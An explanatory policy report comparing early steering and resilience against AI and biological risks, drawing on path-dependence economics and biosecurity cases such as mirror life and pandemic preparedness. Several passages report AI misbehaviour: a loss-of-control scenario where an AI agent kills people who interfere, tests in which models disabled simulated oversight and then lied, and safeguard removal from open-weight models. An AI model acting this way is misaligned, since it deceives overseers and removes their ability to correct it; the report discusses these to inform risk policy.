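# Which AI risks can be avoided by early steering, and which need resilience

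## What is the difference between steering away from a risk and being resilient to it?

Societies can steer away from a new technology's dangers by trying to keep a harmful event from ever beginning, or they can be resilient by making sure they can withstand the event and recover. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this choice awkward because the dangers people associate with it differ a good deal in how far anyone can prevent them. Two cases, one from biology and one from computing, lie near opposite ends of that range.

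Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. In December 2024 a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade immune systems. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) lists disease in people, animals and plants among the harms the group feared. Nobody can yet make a mirror cell. Some of the scientists had worked towards one before deciding against it, and according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* the group does not believe any researchers are now trying to make one. If researchers and their funders hold to that decision while the field is young, the danger may never arise.

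An AI model that can search program code for weaknesses helps both the people who repair software and the people who break into it. If the first company to build such a model never releases it, the capability is still likely to appear elsewhere, and so is its misuse, meaning harm that people cause on purpose with the help of AI. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), new models abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent. Open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the most capable models in the world, according to the same document. Their developers publish the weights, or parameters, which are the numbers set during training, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter the models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in *International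 AI Safety Report 2026* that nobody can recall such a model after its release, because a hosting site can delete its own copy but not the copies on private machines.

### Preventable does not mean easily avoidable

The mirror-life case is an example of early steering, which is a small intervention, made before a technology or practice is entrenched, that changes its path and needs little upkeep afterwards. Such an intervention has lasting effects only where there is path dependence, a process in which early events strongly affect the final outcome. Steering away from mirror life still takes some upkeep, and a decision that a few laboratories can keep today may need policing later. The United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026, as BBC Science Focus reports, that the ability to develop mirror life is growing and that further progress could widen the range of people able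 to attempt it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, treats voluntary commitments by scientists and funders as preparation for stronger action by governments, which might include regulating the enabling technologies.

Early steering is only one kind of prevention, which covers anything that makes a harmful event less likely to begin. A harm can therefore be preventable even if no modest early step would avoid it.

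Licensing AI models becomes harder as training them gets cheaper. Suppose that in 2020 a government had required a licence for training any model with at least as much computing power as GPT-3, the language model OpenAI built that year. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years after GPT-3, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, according to another estimate the paper cites, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3, and the regulator would have had to supervise all of them. It would also have had to lower the threshold, because better algorithms get the same performance from less computation, and a model with the worrying capability would sooner or later fall below the original limit. A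 lower threshold covers smaller firms and, eventually, private individuals. Bernardi and colleagues think government oversight of ever smaller actors would be difficult and undesirable.

Such a regime might still prevent a great deal of harm, but it would be large and would have to continue indefinitely. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that rules aimed at relative capability, which cover only the most advanced models at any given time, may stay feasible for longer. Those rules do not stop older capabilities from spreading. They are a form of nonproliferation (keeping a dangerous capability out of the hands of most actors by restricting access to models, chips or knowledge), and in many cases they provide an adaptation buffer, the time between the first demonstration of a capability at the frontier and its wide availability.

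Society can use that time for response, resilience and adaptation. Response is action to stop a harm from growing after it has begun. Resilience is the capacity to withstand a harm, respond to it and recover, whatever its source. For example, backup power keeps a hospital running whether a hacker or a storm has cut off the grid. Adaptation means changes in society that reduce the harm from an AI capability, assuming the capability exists and spreads.

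### Three layers of defence

Many things that go badly for people pose essentially no threat to the species. The influential paper *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) attributes much of this to three layers of defence. The prevention layer stops most catastrophes from happening, because people tend to notice and discourage activities that hurt them. If a catastrophe happens anyway, the response layer may contain it before it becomes global. If that fails too, the last layer is what the paper calls resilience. People live scattered across the planet, some of them cut off for months at a time or with years of stored food, and a few survivors might rebuild. Extinction requires all three layers to fail, so its probability is the product of the chances of a catastrophe getting through each.

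They then sort risks by how each one gets through each layer. For prevention, they classify a risk by its origin, for response by how it scales, and for resilience by what they call the endgame. Each risk therefore belongs to three classes, one per layer.

| Phase | Class | What marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Natural | No human trigger |
| Origin | Unseen | A few people trigger it, unaware of the possible harm |
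| Origin | Accident | A few people trigger it unintentionally, though the possibility was known |
| Origin | Malicious | A few people trigger it on purpose |
| Origin | Latent | Very many people contribute without knowing of the damage |
| Origin | Commons | Very many people know of the damage and carry on |
| Origin | Conflict | Very many people set out to do harm, as in war |
| Scaling | Large | The damage is already vast when people can first react |
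| Scaling | Leverage | The damage grows in a few big jumps |
| Scaling | Cascading | The damage grows in many moderate steps |
| Endgame | Ubiquity | It is everywhere that people could be |
| Endgame | Vector | People carry it with them wherever they go |
| Endgame | Agency | A deliberate actor tries to reach everyone |
| Endgame | Habitat | The environment can no longer support human life |
| Endgame | Capability | Society loses an ability that it needs in the long run |

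In their example, terrorists release an engineered virus. The origin is malicious, so prevention means combating extremism or keeping dangerous information away from such groups. The virus spreads by cascading, with each infection leading to others, and because the growth is exponential, an early response can achieve far more than a late one. In the endgame the virus is a vector risk, meaning that it reaches only the places people carry it to, so isolated communities, submarine crews and well-stocked shelters offer some protection.

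Their AI example differs at every stage. An AI system learns unexpectedly fast and becomes an agent, a system that pursues goals by acting in the world with little human oversight. It then kills people to keep them from interfering with its objectives. This is an extreme version of what AI researchers call loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class its origin as unseen and its scaling as leverage, assuming that a single algorithmic improvement sets it off, though they accept that the scaling might instead be a rapid cascade. Either way, people would have few chances to intervene. The endgame is agency, and shelters would offer much less protection because an intelligent adversary can anticipate survival plans and act against them.

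Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called the scenario unseen to the extent that nobody then knew of a learning algorithm capable of such behaviour. Researchers have since found rudimentary elements of it in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues describe tests in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. These actions fall far short of killing anyone, but they suggest that the danger now belongs nearer to the accident class, where people know of the possibility and can design failsafes against particular failures.

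### Two meanings of resilience

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the word resilience narrowly, to mean only humanity's ability to survive a catastrophe that has already gone global. Under this definition, a hospital restoring its records from offline backups after a ransomware attack does not count.

Writers on AI policy usually use "resilience" in the wide sense, as in the hospital example. For Bengio and colleagues, a resilient society can resist a shock, keep its vital functions going during it, restore the rest afterwards and become less vulnerable to the next one. Their examples range from vaccine stockpiles to unemployment insurance for workers displaced by AI. The Singapore AI Safety Institute document makes societal resilience a fourth pillar of safety research, alongside risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems and control, on the grounds that efforts to prevent harm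 have not been enough alone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* and advocate resilience as "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks". This report uses the wide sense from here on. It includes most of what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call response, as well as recovery from harms that come nowhere near threatening humanity's survival.

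The wide sense of resilience overlaps with prevention, though. Bengio and colleagues include under "resist" measures that work before anything has gone wrong, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers can catch dangerous sequences. By the definitions above, that is prevention. The overlap is harmless as long as nobody counts the same measure twice when comparing the two approaches.

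### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues instead draw their main distinction between capability-modifying interventions and adaptation. They divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, an initial harm results, and that harm has a wider impact. Capability-modifying interventions act on the first two steps by changing which AI systems exist or who can access them, for instance by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or by releasing it in stages. Adaptation acts on the last three steps and leaves the capability's development and spread as they are. Within adaptation, avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defence makes that use less likely to cause harm, and remedy reduces the damage that follows.

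Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message tailored to a particular person. Suppose a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write such messages in bulk and send them to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to get into the company's systems. The company can practise avoidance by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and a state can do so by credibly threatening punishment. Neither measure changes the model. If the messages are sent anyway, defence consists of training staff to recognise them, installing tools that flag suspicious mail, and restricting the most sensitive files to very few people, who also need a colleague's approval to open them. If someone is fooled and the criminal sells the stolen designs to a foreign state, remedy is still possible. The company may have planted false documents among the real ones,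 and its government can reduce the incentives for engineers to work for the buyer, since a stolen design is often of limited use without its makers' unwritten knowledge. The remedy for an ordinary financial scam is more familiar. A companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, suggests insurance or compensation for the victim.

The same essay offers road traffic as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, crumple zones, enforced speed limits and a change in attitudes to drink-driving all helped; slower cars were not the reason. The precedent is encouraging but inexact, because a crumple zone is part of the car, which makes it more like a safeguard built into a model than a change in society.

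Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls on capability, partly because training is getting cheaper and safeguards fail. Small teams can cheaply strip safeguards from open-weight models, users can bypass them with prompts, and thieves may steal a model. They also object that such controls impede beneficial uses along with harmful ones. Removing knowledge of viruses from a model might hinder a bioterrorist, but it also hinders students and the scientists who fight disease. None of this establishes that the adaptive measures work. Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about the merits of the particular measures they list, and Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures perform against AI risks.

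DNA screening also counts as avoidance in this scheme, because it denies the attacker a necessary material without changing AI models. A measure can be both prevention, because it makes a harmful event less likely to begin, and adaptation, because it takes the AI capability as given. People who accept that a capability will spread can therefore still try to prevent harmful events.

Remedy depends on circumstances more than the other parts of the scheme do, because it needs time and somebody still in a position to act. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some risks may be path-dependent, with permanent damage if a harmful process runs unchecked even for a while. The result is usually called lock-in, a state of affairs that has become very hard or impossible to reverse. Their example of loss of control illustrates the problem. In it, institutions gradually hand more and more of their important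 decisions to AI systems. They propose that government agencies respond by removing harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as antitrust agencies undo corporate decisions that hurt consumers. That works only while the agencies have power over the systems. Where a harm would end in lock-in, remedy can do little, and protection depends mostly on measures taken earlier, including expensive ones that somebody must keep enforcing.

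## When can a small early step remove a risk?

Lock-in is dangerous when the outcome is bad, but it can also protect people. If a safe practice takes hold early and becomes hard to reverse, nobody has to keep defending it. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how early events can have such lasting effects, but they still disagree about how often this happens outside their models.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

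The standard model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which showed that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can commit an economy to one that is not necessarily the best. His earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), illustrated the idea with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Each side becomes more attractive as more drivers choose it, and once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone uses it. Something as trivial as a dog running into the road may be what puts that side ahead.

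In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated machine. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each chooses the technology with the higher payoff at the time. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. For someone who prefers A, the payoff from A is a + r × (the number who have already chosen A), and the payoff from B is b + r × (the number who have already chosen B), where a is larger than b and r is the benefit that each earlier adoption adds. This person chooses B instead once B's lead in adoptions exceeds (a − b)/r. The reverse holds for those who prefer B. Once either technology's lead passes its threshold, every later adopter chooses that technology.

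In Puffert's example in *Path Dependence*, an adopter initially gets a benefit of 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its benefit, so a lead of more than 20 adoptions outweighs anyone's preference. Until then, the lead changes at random, like a running tally of coin tosses, and it takes about 440 adopters on average before one technology is 21 ahead. During that period, an adopter who picks A instead of B raises A's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, but once the lead reaches 21, one adopter's choice makes no difference.

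None of this happens if a technology gets worse as more people adopt it. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as builders use up the good dam sites. Any early lead then shrinks, and the early accidents average out. Early steering therefore works only if some feedback strengthens whichever option gets ahead.

Acting early can be much cheaper, as in a second set of figures from Arthur, which Puffert also reproduces. A's payoff again starts at 10 and rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. B's starts at only 4 but rises by 3, so B would be better after 30 adoptions. Everyone still chooses A, because nobody gains by being the first to choose B. A government that wanted B could pay the first 20 adopters the difference, about 63 units in total. If it waited until 90 people had chosen A, it would have to pay 50 adopters a total of about 380 units. Climate economists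 make a related argument, known as directed technical change, for early subsidies to clean technology.

### The value of the first draw

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) compares this kind of competition to a Pólya urn, a model from probability theory. In the simplest version, the urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

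If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so red's share is 2/3; if it is blue, red's share is 1/3. Each later draw leaves red's share unchanged on average, so these are also the expected long-run shares. From 2/3, for example, red's share rises to 3/4 with probability 2/3 and falls to 1/2 with probability 1/3, which averages 2/3. The colour of the first ball therefore changes the expected final share by 1/3. Just before the hundredth draw the urn holds 101 balls, so the colour of the next ball changes the expected share by only 1/102. The effect of draw number n is 1/(n + 2).

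The first draw has 34 times as much influence as the hundredth, but even after a red first draw, blue ends up with the larger share one time in four. Someone who could choose the first ball would improve the odds a good deal but would still have to watch the next few draws.

The simple urn also settles at some mixture of the two colours. For one colour to take over, the feedback has to be stronger, so that a colour's chance of selection grows faster than its share. David cites a theorem by Arthur and two colleagues that one colour's share tends to 100 per cent in urns with unbounded increasing returns.

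### What the models leave out

In Arthur's model, adopters cannot wait to see how things turn out. Their payoffs depend only on past choices, so they have no reason to guess what others will do next. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can promote it or set its price. Arthur accepted these limits in 1983 to keep the analysis simple. The 1989 article adds that expectations about later adopters can make lock-in worse.

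The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think the omissions matter more than that. According to Puffert, they argued in 1995 that an inferior technology should rarely win if people can foresee the results and coordinate their choices. In the example above, a company that owned B could cover the 63 units by selling below cost, then make the money back once B was ahead. On this view, a bad outcome persists only where fixing it would cost more than the fix is worth.

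Puffert answers that foresight is usually poor when a technology is new. Adopters and suppliers may both believe that A will stay ahead, and by the time they learn otherwise the market has settled on A. This is a reasonable defence of Arthur, but poor foresight also makes early steering harder, because a government choosing which technology to subsidise can't see ahead any better than the company can.

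### The evidence from keyboards and railways

The best-known real case is the QWERTY keyboard. In David's account, Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its typebars from clashing, and Remington began producing the machine after 1873. By the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Some rival designs had no typebars to clash and used a more sensible layout.

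Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and teachers taught it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well, since changing the keys was cheaper than retraining typists.

David considered the result a mistake. August Dvorak and a colleague patented a rival layout in 1932, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s apparently showed that retraining a group of typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) replied that there was "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. According to Puffert, they showed that the experiments behind the dramatic claims were dubious, and they cited ergonomic studies that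 put Dvorak's advantage at between 2 and 6 per cent. Donald Norman, an ergonomics expert, estimates about 10 per cent. Puffert accepts that switching would not be worth the cost, but notes that Liebowitz and Margolis did not address David's point about who taught typing and on which keyboard.

Others doubt that chance had much to do with QWERTY's success. Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, counted how often typing *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington would strike two neighbouring typebars in succession, the cause of jams. This would happen about once every 860 words with QWERTY, once every 27 with Dvorak's layout and once every 14 with an alphabetical one. QWERTY was therefore very well engineered for that machine, though this does not explain why it outlived the typebars. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) also describes laboratory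 experiments in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for people staying with an inferior product over time and found no cases.

Railways offer better evidence that an early choice can last. George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because the mining tramway where he had learned the trade used that width. Rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Later railways copied the lines they connected to, and more than half of the world's routes now use Stephenson's gauge. Puffert reports that many engineers would prefer a broader gauge if they could start again, but do not think the gain would justify the cost of converting. The greater loss came from regions choosing different gauges. Spain still has its own because changing it would cost an estimated $5 billion.

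Lock-in can sometimes be reversed, but with difficulty. British railways kept using small, outdated coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although replacing them and the associated infrastructure would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent, according to research that Puffert cites. Separate collieries and other firms owned the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until a large proportion had been replaced. The old wagons finally disappeared after the government nationalised the railways and the coal industry.

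These cases support the claim that early events can shape a technology for a century or more. They give much less support to the claim that markets often settle on something far worse than the alternative, and David warned that one story could not show how much of the world works this way. Of these two claims, early steering depends only on the first, but it also requires somebody to know at the time which way to steer. The early railway builders did not foresee how their local lines would join up.

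### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, called this difficulty the dilemma of control. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people can control a technology early on, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become slow and expensive.

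*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the effects on social life. Today the harms are well known, but so much else depends on cars that changing them means changing many other technologies too.

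Collingridge concluded that societies should favour decisions they can correct quickly and cheaply, and should keep several technical options open. Genus and Stirling give the example of a system made of many small production units, which is more flexible than one made of a few very large ones. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. If people knew nothing about the future, they might as well choose at random. Croy's answer is that prediction comes in degrees. The consequences of the electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car had been in 1908, because so much about the electric car was already familiar.

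The historical record partly supports this. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviewed some forty years of experience and found that societies often manage the risks of a new technology well when it does harm in a familiar way, such as through a pollutant regulators already understand. They did worse when the way it did harm was newly discovered. By the time chemists worked out in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer, industry was already using them on a large scale.

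Parson also found possible successes where knowledge was very poor but control was strong. In the early 1970s, biologists worried that combining DNA from different organisms might cause a catastrophe. They paused the research, assessed the danger and resumed under tighter safety rules. A small, close-knit group of scientists and their public funders could do this because the danger came from the research itself, before any product existed. No catastrophe followed, though Parson concedes that this may have been luck. The researchers who have turned away from mirror life are in a similar position. Parson puts AI in a harder category, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology, because the term "AI" covers many capabilities whose risks depend on how people use them. A rule aimed at "AI" may therefore cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

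### The case for waiting

Even someone who correctly identifies a danger may work on the wrong part of it. The further away an existential risk (one that threatens humanity's survival or long-term future) is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) calls this problem nearsightedness. In Ord's example, a person spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer, but another risk may turn out to matter more, regulation may have been a better approach, or ordinary AI researchers may have done the same work anyway. Later researchers may also have better tools, and some problems might be easier to leave to future AI systems. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

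Ord lists other kinds of work that gain from an early start. One is course setting, which means finding and correcting the direction of the effort to reduce risk. A movement that is training specialists for one danger when it should be training generalists wastes less effort if it notices early. The list also includes building skills, attracting people and money, and starting research that must be done in many sequential stages. Money and political influence are more likely to stay useful than specific research, because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter. General preparedness, such as a hospital's backup power, has the same advantage.

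Readers of the essay objected in 2014 that direct work on a problem teaches things that abstract planning cannot, and that interesting research is what first attracts people to a movement. Ord had already allowed for some such early research. The argument for waiting also depends on having enough time, so it gets weaker as the expected date of human-level AI gets closer. Ord was relying on surveys in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050.

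### Dangers that keep coming back

Even if people know the danger, act in time and choose the right measure, they may avoid it only temporarily.

A catastrophe with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 39 per cent chance of happening at least once in 50 years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), because avoiding it means getting through every one of those years. Making one year completely safe would lower the 50-year risk by only about 0.6 of a percentage point. Halving the risk in every year would lower it to about 22 per cent.

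The same arithmetic applies to large numbers of people. If 1,000 independent actors each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them causes one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If half of them are persuaded to give up the dangerous activity, the chance is still about 39 per cent. These figures assume that the actors' chances are unrelated, which they often are not. Taking away something all the actors need, such as a rare material, lowers every actor's chance at once and can reduce the risk far more than persuading them one by one.

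The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a state risk comes from being in a certain condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. *State vs. step risk* describes AI as perhaps the clearest example. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged the state risks of waiting in a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it. *Superintelligence 27* also mentions a reason to hurry: advanced technology may save people who would otherwise die in the coming century.

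Early steering suits step risks better than state risks, because people who take a step safely do not have to take it again. A danger can be both. Creating the first mirror cell would be a step, and scientists can decline to take it, but the world faces a state risk as long as anyone is able to take it. Similarly, an AI transition that went well could leave behind models that people might misuse in any later year.

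The number of actors who have to cooperate also matters. In the contents of *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett separates single best efforts, which one country or a small group can supply alone, from weakest-link goals, which depend on the states that contribute the least. The Resources article *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* imagines an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years. One successful deflection would save everybody, and the article argues that a single country would have reason enough to pay for it. This argument assumes everyone knows the asteroid is coming, whereas Collingridge thought people could know much less about a new technology.

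Adding participants makes success more likely when only one of them has to succeed (a best-effort goal) and less likely when all of them do (a weakest-link goal). If ten countries each had an independent, even chance of deflecting the asteroid, the chance that all ten would fail would be about 0.1 per cent. If safety instead required all ten to refrain from something, and each had an independent, even chance of doing so, the chance that all ten would refrain would also be about 0.1 per cent.

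Keeping a dangerous technology from being built is usually a weakest-link goal. Eradicating a disease is one too, because a single country where it survives can reinfect the others. But the effort against a disease can mostly stop once the disease is gone, while restraint has to continue for as long as the technology remains possible to build.

### Five questions

Early steering can thus fail because people know too little, because the choice depends on too many people, because the choice does not last, or because the danger returns. The following questions are this report's own, drawn from the arguments above, and later sections apply them to particular AI risks.

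1. Do people know of the danger before they make the choice?
2. Do few actors hold the choice?
3. Does the choice last without constant enforcement?
4. Is the danger gone once people have avoided it?
5. If it strikes, can people still respond and recover?

The first four questions test whether early steering can work, and the fifth tests resilience. Most answers will be matters of degree. The third and fourth can have different answers, because a choice may hold while the danger arrives by another route. Deflecting an asteroid is permanent, for instance, but doesn't stop the next one. If the answer to any of the first four is no, more demanding kinds of prevention are still available.

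A risk can pass both tests, as when a committee learns of a security flaw in a technical standard shortly before publishing it. If the committee corrects the flaw, every manufacturer will build on the corrected version. If it doesn't, users can still patch their devices at some cost. An asteroid large enough to end humanity passes only the steering test, provided astronomers see it in time and somebody can deflect it. Ordinary email fraud passes only the resilience test, because many people can attempt it on any day but a bank can often refund the victim. A cheap weapon that thousands of people could build and that would leave no survivors would fail both tests.

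## What does biosecurity show about prevention and preparedness?

Biosecurity protects people, animals and crops from dangerous organisms, whether they come from nature, an accident or an attack. People in the field have tried both to stop particular dangers from arising and to prepare for those that arise anyway. Their clearest attempt at prevention is the effort to keep mirror life from being created, and COVID-19 was the largest test of preparedness so far.

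### Refusing to build mirror life

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned about mirror bacteria in December 2024, in *Confronting risks of mirror life*. They write that most of them at first doubted that such bacteria could pose a major risk, and that some had long hoped to create them. They changed their minds after examining how living things defend themselves. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules and might miss a mirror version. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, though they called their analysis uncertain.

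Recovery from such an event would be very hard. Adamala and colleagues expect new antibiotics or resistant crops to protect only some people and places, because nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems. They still suggest research on detection and countermeasures in case prevention fails, as long as it does not involve building the bacteria.

A halt looked feasible because nobody was close to success. The group thought the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances, which limits how many laboratories could try. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. Stopping would also sacrifice little. Mirror-image molecules may make useful long-lasting medicines, but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria. The group asked funders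 and governments to refuse research that aims to create mirror bacteria, but wanted no new restrictions on mirror molecules for medicine.

It also rejected the compromise of building a version that could survive only in the laboratory. Accidents happen even in high-security laboratories, and once such an organism existed, other people could remove its safeguards or repeat the work without including any. People can also remove the safeguards from open-weight AI models.

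Since then, some of the voluntary restraint has become mandatory. Researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Some signatories argue in Think Global Health that self-restraint is not enough, since a motivated bad actor would be very hard to stop once the technology was feasible. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and become ineligible for new life sciences grants for up to five years.

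The policy works through federal funding, so it has little power over laboratories that receive none. It acknowledges that stopping all such work in the United States will need further legislation. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, no government had banned mirror-life research by law as of September, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban made sense yet. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that experts almost all agree nobody should build mirror life, but that preventing it is proving harder than one might think.

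People know of the danger from mirror life, few could create it, and recovery would be very hard. These answers to the first, second and fifth of the five questions make the case for early steering about as strong as it gets, though people still have to maintain the restraint.

Most kinds of dangerous research are harder to separate from useful research. The same US policy ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread more easily. The American Society for Microbiology objected that some banned categories are so broad that the policy will impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Huxiu reports that about half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which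 spreads slowly and is treatable. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict.

### Paying every year to prevent spillover

No single decision could end natural pandemics. New strains of influenza caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and COVID-19 followed about a decade later. Many pandemics begin with spillover, in which a virus passes from an animal to a person. Hunting, the wildlife trade, livestock farming and forest clearance all create opportunities for spillover, and preventing one case does not prevent the next.

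*Ecology and Economics for Pandemic Prevention* (Dobson et al., 2020) estimated that a global programme to reduce the risk of pandemics would cost between $22.0 billion and $31.2 billion a year. The largest item, at $19.4 billion, was ending the trade in wild meat in China. Halving deforestation in the places where spillover risk is highest would cost between $1.5 billion and $9.6 billion. The rest would pay for monitoring the wildlife trade, protecting livestock and detecting outbreaks early. Subtracting the climate benefit of the preserved forests reduces the total to between $17.7 billion and $26.9 billion. The paper estimated the damage from COVID-19 at between $8.1 trillion and $15.8 trillion, including a monetary value for the lives lost.

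These figures can be used to calculate how much the programme would have to reduce the risk of a pandemic to pay for itself, but not how much it actually would. If a pandemic costing $8.1 trillion has a 1 per cent chance of starting in any year, the expected loss is $81 billion a year. At $26.9 billion a year, the programme would break even if it cut that chance by a third. With the higher damage estimate and the lower cost, it would need to cut the chance by only about 11 per cent. Nobody has run such a programme on this scale, so it is uncertain whether it could achieve even the smaller reduction.

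Bernstein and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *The Costs and Benefits of Primary Prevention of Zoonotic Pandemics*. They estimated that viruses passing from animals to people would kill an average of 3.3 million people a year at today's population, based on the record since 1918. They valued these lives at a minimum of $350 billion a year, compared with a cost of about $20 billion for better surveillance, control of the wildlife trade and less deforestation. The valuation is cautious, at little more than $100,000 a life. The death estimate is less cautious, because the 1918 influenza heavily influences the average and medicine has improved a great deal since then.

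Bernstein and colleagues objected to plans that start only once people are ill, and the calculations support their objection. But governments in many countries would have to pay the high cost of this prevention every year, indefinitely, and it would do nothing about a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack.

### Preparing for an unknown pathogen

The best-known plan for responding faster is the 100 Days Mission. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development, proposed it in 2021, and the G7 governments backed it. It aims to have a safe and effective vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. For COVID-19, the first emergency approval by a leading regulator came 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Barnsley and colleagues (2024) used a mathematical model to estimate that meeting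 the 100-day target would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths from COVID-19.

Much of the time saved would come from work done in advance. Viruses fall into families, about 25 of which are known to infect people. Researchers can develop and test a prototype vaccine for one virus in each family, then adapt it when a related virus appears. The mission can therefore help against an unforeseen virus if it resembles one already studied. It would help much less against a pathogen that resists vaccination. Despite enormous effort over more than four decades, there is still no HIV vaccine.

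Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who also signed the mirror-life warning, argued in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that vaccines would come too late for the worst attacks. He expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people might be able to start a pandemic on their own, and AI may increase that number. "Delay" means slowing the spread of that ability, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and making institutions legally liable for catastrophic accidents. These measures depend on people having some idea of which sequences or experiments are dangerous, so they are weakest against entirely new threats.

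"Detect" does not have that limitation. Laboratories would regularly sequence all the genetic material in samples from sewage or travellers and look for any sequence that was becoming exponentially more common. They would not need to know the pathogen beforehand, whereas a conventional test finds only what it was designed to find. Doctors may also miss a disease whose symptoms take months or years to appear. Detection is useful only if somebody is ready to act on it.

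"Defend" means preventing infection without a drug or vaccine. Esvelt wanted enough good protective equipment to let essential workers keep food, water, power and law enforcement going during an outbreak. A well-fitting respirator filters particles out of the air whichever pathogen they carry. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light can likewise protect everybody in a room, even before anyone knows there is an outbreak. These measures would do little against a disease spread by insects or contaminated food. The equipment also has to be in place beforehand, and people have to wear the respirators.

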